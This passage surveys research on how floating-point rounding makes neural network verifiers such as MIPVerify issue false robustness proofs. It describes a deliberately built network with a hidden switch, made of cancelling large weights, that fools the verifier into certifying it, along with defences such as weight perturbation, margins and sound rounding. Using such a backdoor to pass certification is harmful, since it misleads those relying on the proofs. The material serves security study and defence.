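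Jia and Rinard measured the 26% success rate on images they had moved to the edge of provable robustness, so it is not an error rate for MIPVerify. It could also have been higher, since they attribute the unsuccessful cases to MIPVerify timeouts, which stopped them from getting close enough to the edge, and to differences between MIPVerify's arithmetic and PyTorch's. They succeeded whenever the correct label's remaining lead was below $8.3 \times 10^{-7}$, and the largest lead they overcame was $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

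Jia and Rinard also gave the MNIST images to CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the dimmed ones. CROWN's approximation left a margin larger than the rounding error, which an exact method lacks. That margin protects only against small errors, however, and they also designed a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

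### A network built to deceive the verifier

Zombori and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who designs the network and then submits it for certification. Their network contains very large weights whose effects cancel, leaving a small remainder that determines the label. The remainder survives in the deployed order of operations but disappears inside the solver, as the 2020 does in the example above, so the solver misses half of the network's behaviour.

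"Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier" tested MIPVerify on 8,500 versions of a tiny network whose large weights cause floating-point rounding errors. Every version had a counterexample, but MIPVerify always reported that none existed, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK. When the large weights were disguised to make the network look more normal, MIPVerify still missed the counterexample almost every time.

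They then built the same mechanism into the convolutional MNIST network from MIPVerify's ablation, as a hidden switch that changes the predicted label when a small change to the image turns it on. The change to the image is at most 0.05, so at ε = 0.1 every test image has a counterexample and the true adversarial error is 100%. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network.

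Ordinary attacks found counterexamples that the proof had ruled out. PGD found them for more than 30% of the images and another attack for more than 90%, so anyone who ran these attacks would have noticed the problem. But after a small change to the switch, both attacks missed them too.

In preliminary tests of other tools, Neurify wrongly declared safe all 1,000 images it processed, but it also produced invalid numbers among its bounds, so a bug may partly explain the errors. Nnenum was wrong on 180 of 980 images and undecided on the rest. A mode of ERAN that combines approximation with MILP was wrong on 33 of 980, even though its developers had designed the approximation to account for rounding. ReluVal found the counterexamples in the tiny network but couldn't process the convolutional one.

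Neither group tested Venus. It computes symbolic bounds much as Neurify does and relies on Gurobi for the search, so there is little reason to expect it to resist networks like these.

As a simple defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed changing every weight by a tiny random fraction before verification, for example by up to one part in a billion. The large weights then no longer cancel exactly. With weights around $2^{54}$, the mismatch is in the millions, so a remainder of 1 no longer determines the outcome. About half the time, the sign of the mismatch permanently disables the switch. Otherwise the switch still works, but it depends on a number too large to be lost in rounding.

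In the tiny networks where the switch survived, MIPVerify with Gurobi now found the counterexample every time. With changes of one part in a billion to the MNIST network, it found a counterexample for 98.3% of the images, but with changes of one part in a thousand, it found one for only 75.85%. A single random change disables the switch about half the time, and verifying the changed network then gives no information about the original. The chance that five independent changes would all disable the switch is only about 3%, but each change requires another full verification. A certifying authority could also approve the changed network instead of the original, since a disabled switch does no harm.

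The defence targets one attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect others to be possible. Making the verifier more precise wouldn't prevent every attack either, because an attacker could design a network whose deployed version makes a rounding error that the more precise verifier misses.

### How often ordinary networks are affected

None of this implies that the published figures for ordinary networks are wrong. The best direct evidence comes from the same experiments, in which Zombori and colleagues verified the original MNIST network again after changing its weights by up to one part in a million and one part in a billion. MIPVerify gave the same answer for every test image, so the adversarial error remained 4.38%. Changes of up to one part in a thousand moved it only to 4.37%. A result that depended on a lucky rounding error would probably have shifted, but a systematic error in the solver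 could go undetected.

A rough calculation supports this. On that network, 249 correctly classified test images have a counterexample within 0.1. If rounding can shift the distance at which a label changes by 0.00001, and the 249 distances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, the expected number of images close enough to the limit for rounding to matter is 249 × (0.00001 / 0.1), or about 0.025. Even if the distances were ten times as dense near 0.1, the expected number would be about 0.25 in a test set of 10,000.

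Murray looked for such cases directly, using a different certifier and the $l_2$ norm. On three ordinarily trained networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, a PGD search at the standard radii found no counterexample with ordinary pixel values for any certified test image. PGD can miss counterexamples, so this result is evidence that none exist but does not prove it.

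Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, seem to contradict this. They broke as many as 15% of the certificates for an unmodified MNIST network, using unmodified test images and a verifier based on bound propagation. But they set each radius to match a counterexample they had already found, which put it at the edge of the guarantee. The 15% also includes cases where rounding made the perturbation look slightly smaller than it was. When they required the true $l_2$ distance to be within the radius, the success rate fell but stayed above zero.

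Researchers have reported some errors in normal use. Jia and Rinard mention that others had seen occasional wrong answers from Reluplex and MIPVerify on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify had returned invalid numbers on pruned networks. Zhu and colleagues also reported false counterexamples from Venus. These reports are good reasons to check individual answers, but they don't establish an error rate, and nobody seems to have measured one for the MILP tools on ordinary networks.

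### Remedies and their price

Running each counterexample through the deployed network eliminates the false ones, which makes the lower bound on the adversarial error reliable. The upper bound depends on the proofs, which can't be checked this way because each covers infinitely many images.

The easiest precaution for proofs is to add a margin. A user who needs robustness at radius 0.1 can verify at a slightly larger radius, or require the correct label to lead by some minimum. A required lead of 0.001 would have been three times the largest lead that Jia and Rinard overcame. But they reject margins as a guarantee because the size of the error depends on the network. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the labels unchanged but makes the rounding errors 1,000 times larger. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after reducing the certified radius by 0.1.

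To show how badly a fixed margin can fail, Murray added large constants to the MNIST network that cancel in exact arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 test images at the standard radius. But the rounding errors grew about a million-fold, and 24 of those certificates were now false. On the altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

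A margin is a guarantee if someone proves it exceeds the rounding error. One way to do this is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true value always lies between them. Jin and colleagues recommend this for computing certified radii. Jia and Rinard think it could also work for MILP solvers, with less computation than exact arithmetic, but the verifier would also have to round this way in every step that produces the MILP. The proof would then hold only for certain implementations of the network, so switching to the Winograd method or a lower-precision chip could invalidate it.

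Murray's method calculates how far the deployed scores can stray from the exact ones anywhere within the radius, and requires the correct label to lead by that much more. It takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It rejected all the certificates that the counterexamples had refuted, and lost few valid ones except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifying program is separate and unverified. The method suits fully connected networks trained for this type of certificate, so it can't replace a MILP verifier on an arbitrary network. Allowing for rounding can also eliminate far more certificates. A GPU version of ERAN that does so lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's networks at single precision.

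Exact arithmetic removes rounding from the verifier. Jia and Rinard wrote that exact MILP solvers existed but were slow, and that nobody had applied them to neural networks. The bounds would also need exact arithmetic, and the proof would apply only to a network that itself ran in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of supported. Murray found exact fractions too slow at scale even for measuring the size of weight matrices, which takes much less computation than solving a MILP.

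The last option is to change the network so that rounding can't affect it. Suppose every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/64. Every product, and every sum of products, is then a multiple of 1/4,096. If the hardware's error is always below half of that, or about 0.00012, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple restores the exact value, regardless of the order of the additions. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. Jia and Rinard name binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, as the extreme case. Sound and complete verifiers already existed for these networks. The drawback is that someone has to train a different network to be accurate and robust under these restrictions, and at the time researchers had studied this much less than training ordinary networks.
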